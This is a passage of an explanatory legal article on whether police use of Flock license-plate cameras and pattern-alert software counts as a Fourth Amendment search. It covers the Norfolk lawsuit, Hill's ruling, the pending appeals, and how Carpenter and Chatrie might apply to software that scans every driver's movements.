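The cell-tower records in *Carpenter* were about 60 times denser than the record of Kyle's car, which is the best evidence for the judges who say that plate readers don't capture the whole of anyone's movements. But a sparse record can still reveal a lot. Fifty sightings were enough to show a drive most of the way to California and back, and six would show the hospital technician's regular trips to Boise. When a car spends the night in a driveway, police can also guess where its owner was without any readings from those hours.

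The rate for Kyle's car was nearly three times Sturdivant's, so the two rulings may conflict less than their results suggest. Calabrese limited his decision to the record before him. He might have ruled differently if police had obtained 50 sightings across several states after seeing only an out-of-state plate.

### The Norfolk lawsuit

The fullest challenge to the cameras comes from two drivers, Lee Schmidt and Crystal Arrington, who object to the city of Norfolk, Virginia, operating the system at all. They sued the city and its police chief on 21 October 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2024). The Institute for Justice's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum in Support of Their Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) says that Norfolk police use 176 Flock cameras across the city.

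The trial judge ruled for the city. According to Smalley's summary of the decision, the cameras don't capture all of a person's movements because they record only fixed places on public roads and don't track drivers constantly.

In a second brief by the Institute for Justice (2025), the drivers answer that surveillance can invade privacy without recording every movement. They focus on what police can deduce from the readings rather than how much of each journey the cameras miss. That is probably the better test, since even the phone records in *Carpenter* only placed the suspect within an area of one-eighth of a square mile to four square miles. But it is vaguer, because a judge can count cameras more easily than assess what police could deduce from their readings.

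The drivers have appealed to the Fourth Circuit, where outside groups have filed briefs, including one published by NYU School of Law (2026). A 2021 ruling by that court gives them some reason for hope. In *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department*, it ruled against Baltimore's use of aerial surveillance, even though the planes flew only in daylight. The court later split seven to seven over whether police had searched Chatrie's phone records. Its judges must now decide how the Supreme Court's answer in that case applies to a city full of cameras.

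### Flock's response and the state of the appeals

Flock claims that Hill's decision was out of line, and cites several recent decisions in Oklahoma as part of its support. It expects a higher court to overturn the ruling, according to *US judge rules a warrantless Flock search was unconstitutional* (Constantin, 2026). Flock itself can't appeal because it is not a party to Kyle's prosecution.

MacLean and Zwillinger (2026), in the law firm commentary *Oklahoma Federal Court Finds Warrantless ALPR Search Violated the Fourth Amendment*, likewise described *Hill* as departing from the previous consensus. But many of the rulings behind that consensus came before *Chatrie*, so they can't show how judges will interpret that decision.

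The little evidence on that point favours Flock. Reason reported that in September 2026 Judge Virginia Phillips, of the federal court in central California, held that querying Flock's database is not a search and requires no probable cause. The day after Hill's decision, another California judge dismissed a challenge to San Jose's cameras. The plaintiffs there relied on the state constitution, so the dismissal is weak evidence of how courts will apply the Fourth Amendment, but Reason called it much more typical of how such lawsuits end.

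Lawyers who oppose warrantless look-ups expect this to change. Robert Frommer, who directs the Institute for Justice's Fourth Amendment project, told Smalley he expected the ruling to be "the first of many to come". The institute has a stake in the question through its Norfolk lawsuit. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor who has written a book on digital evidence, thought Hill's decision followed directly from *Chatrie*. He thought she had treated the cameras as a tracking system, while other judges had treated them as a clever device for reading plates.

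By 7 October the authorities had not said whether they would appeal Hill's ruling. Federal prosecutors normally have 30 days to appeal an order excluding evidence, so they should have decided by early November, but it is unclear what they decided. An appeal would go to the Tenth Circuit, whose earlier decisions on plate look-ups, Ramdial and Frazier, were about whether the look-up had delayed the driver. Hill's ruling does not bind other judges, but a Tenth Circuit decision on whether the look-up was itself a search would bind federal courts in six states.

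Porter has taken his case to the Supreme Court. It is unclear whether the justices have acted on it.

### Software that reads everyone's history

None of these courts ruled on software that checks every driver's movements without an officer entering a plate, so applying their reasoning to pattern alerts requires inference.

Under the *Porter* and Norfolk view, pattern alerts probably need no warrant. If a camera may record the technician's car and an officer may look up the sightings, it seems police may also have a program compare them, since they would only be studying information they already had. But this argument depends on gaps in the record of a car's movements, so it weakens with each camera that police connect. Police could learn little about where anyone lived or worked from Gautier's ten cameras, but they could learn much more from a program that draws on a large share of Flock's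 national network and looks for cars that cross state lines.

Hill's reasoning strongly supports the opposite conclusion. She objected that police could store everyone's whereabouts and consult them whenever convenient, and pattern software searches them all the time. The software goes through every car's movements before singling any out, whereas Alaniz at least had one car in mind, though for a bad reason.

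A court that followed Hill would still have to decide who was searched and when. In *Chatrie*, the search took place when police gained access to the records. If Flock's computers check a million cars and send police an alert about ten, the company could argue that police have learned only about those ten drivers. Under that argument, the technician would have a complaint, but her neighbour, whose trips the program checked without alerting police, might not.

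Whether police need a warrant could also depend on who chose the pattern. The Fourth Amendment restricts the government and anyone working on its behalf, but not a company acting on its own. In Westchester, officers entered the criteria themselves and searched the county's records, so the county could hardly argue that someone else did the searching. If Flock designed the pattern and sent an alert that no officer had requested, police could compare the alert to a tip from a private citizen, though that comparison is weaker when police pay the company for alerts.

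Police might also compare the software to a drug dog, but the comparison probably fails. The Supreme Court held in *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005) that a dog's sniff during a lawful stop is not a search, because it can reveal only the presence of contraband. An alert about trips to Boise, by contrast, reveals legal travel.

Short storage periods may not solve the constitutional problem either. Hill was concerned with tracking over an extended period, and an agency that keeps readings for seven days could argue that a week is too short to count. But *Carpenter* also involved seven days, and two hours were enough in *Chatrie*. The agency would have to persuade a court that a week of sightings on public roads deserves less protection than two hours of phone data. It might succeed, because people carry their phones indoors.

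The next decision in Chatrie's case could matter more for pattern alerts than another ruling on a single car. The Fourth Circuit has to decide whether police, before they suspected anyone, could lawfully demand records of everyone near the credit union. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson objected in a separate opinion that officers had then chosen whom to examine more closely without giving a judge any criteria. In August a federal judge in Mississippi ruled that police may not collect the records of every phone that used a given cell tower, even with a warrant, because such warrants name no suspect.

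Police in those cases at least knew that a crime had happened and when, so a warrant to look through everyone's travel for possible couriers would be even harder to justify.

A ruling in a criminal case would mainly help drivers whom police caught with something and who found out about the alert. The Norfolk suit could help more drivers, because Schmidt and Arrington don't need to show that any officer looked them up. If the Fourth Circuit accepts their argument that the system itself tracks them, a driver could challenge pattern software without waiting for an alert about her car.
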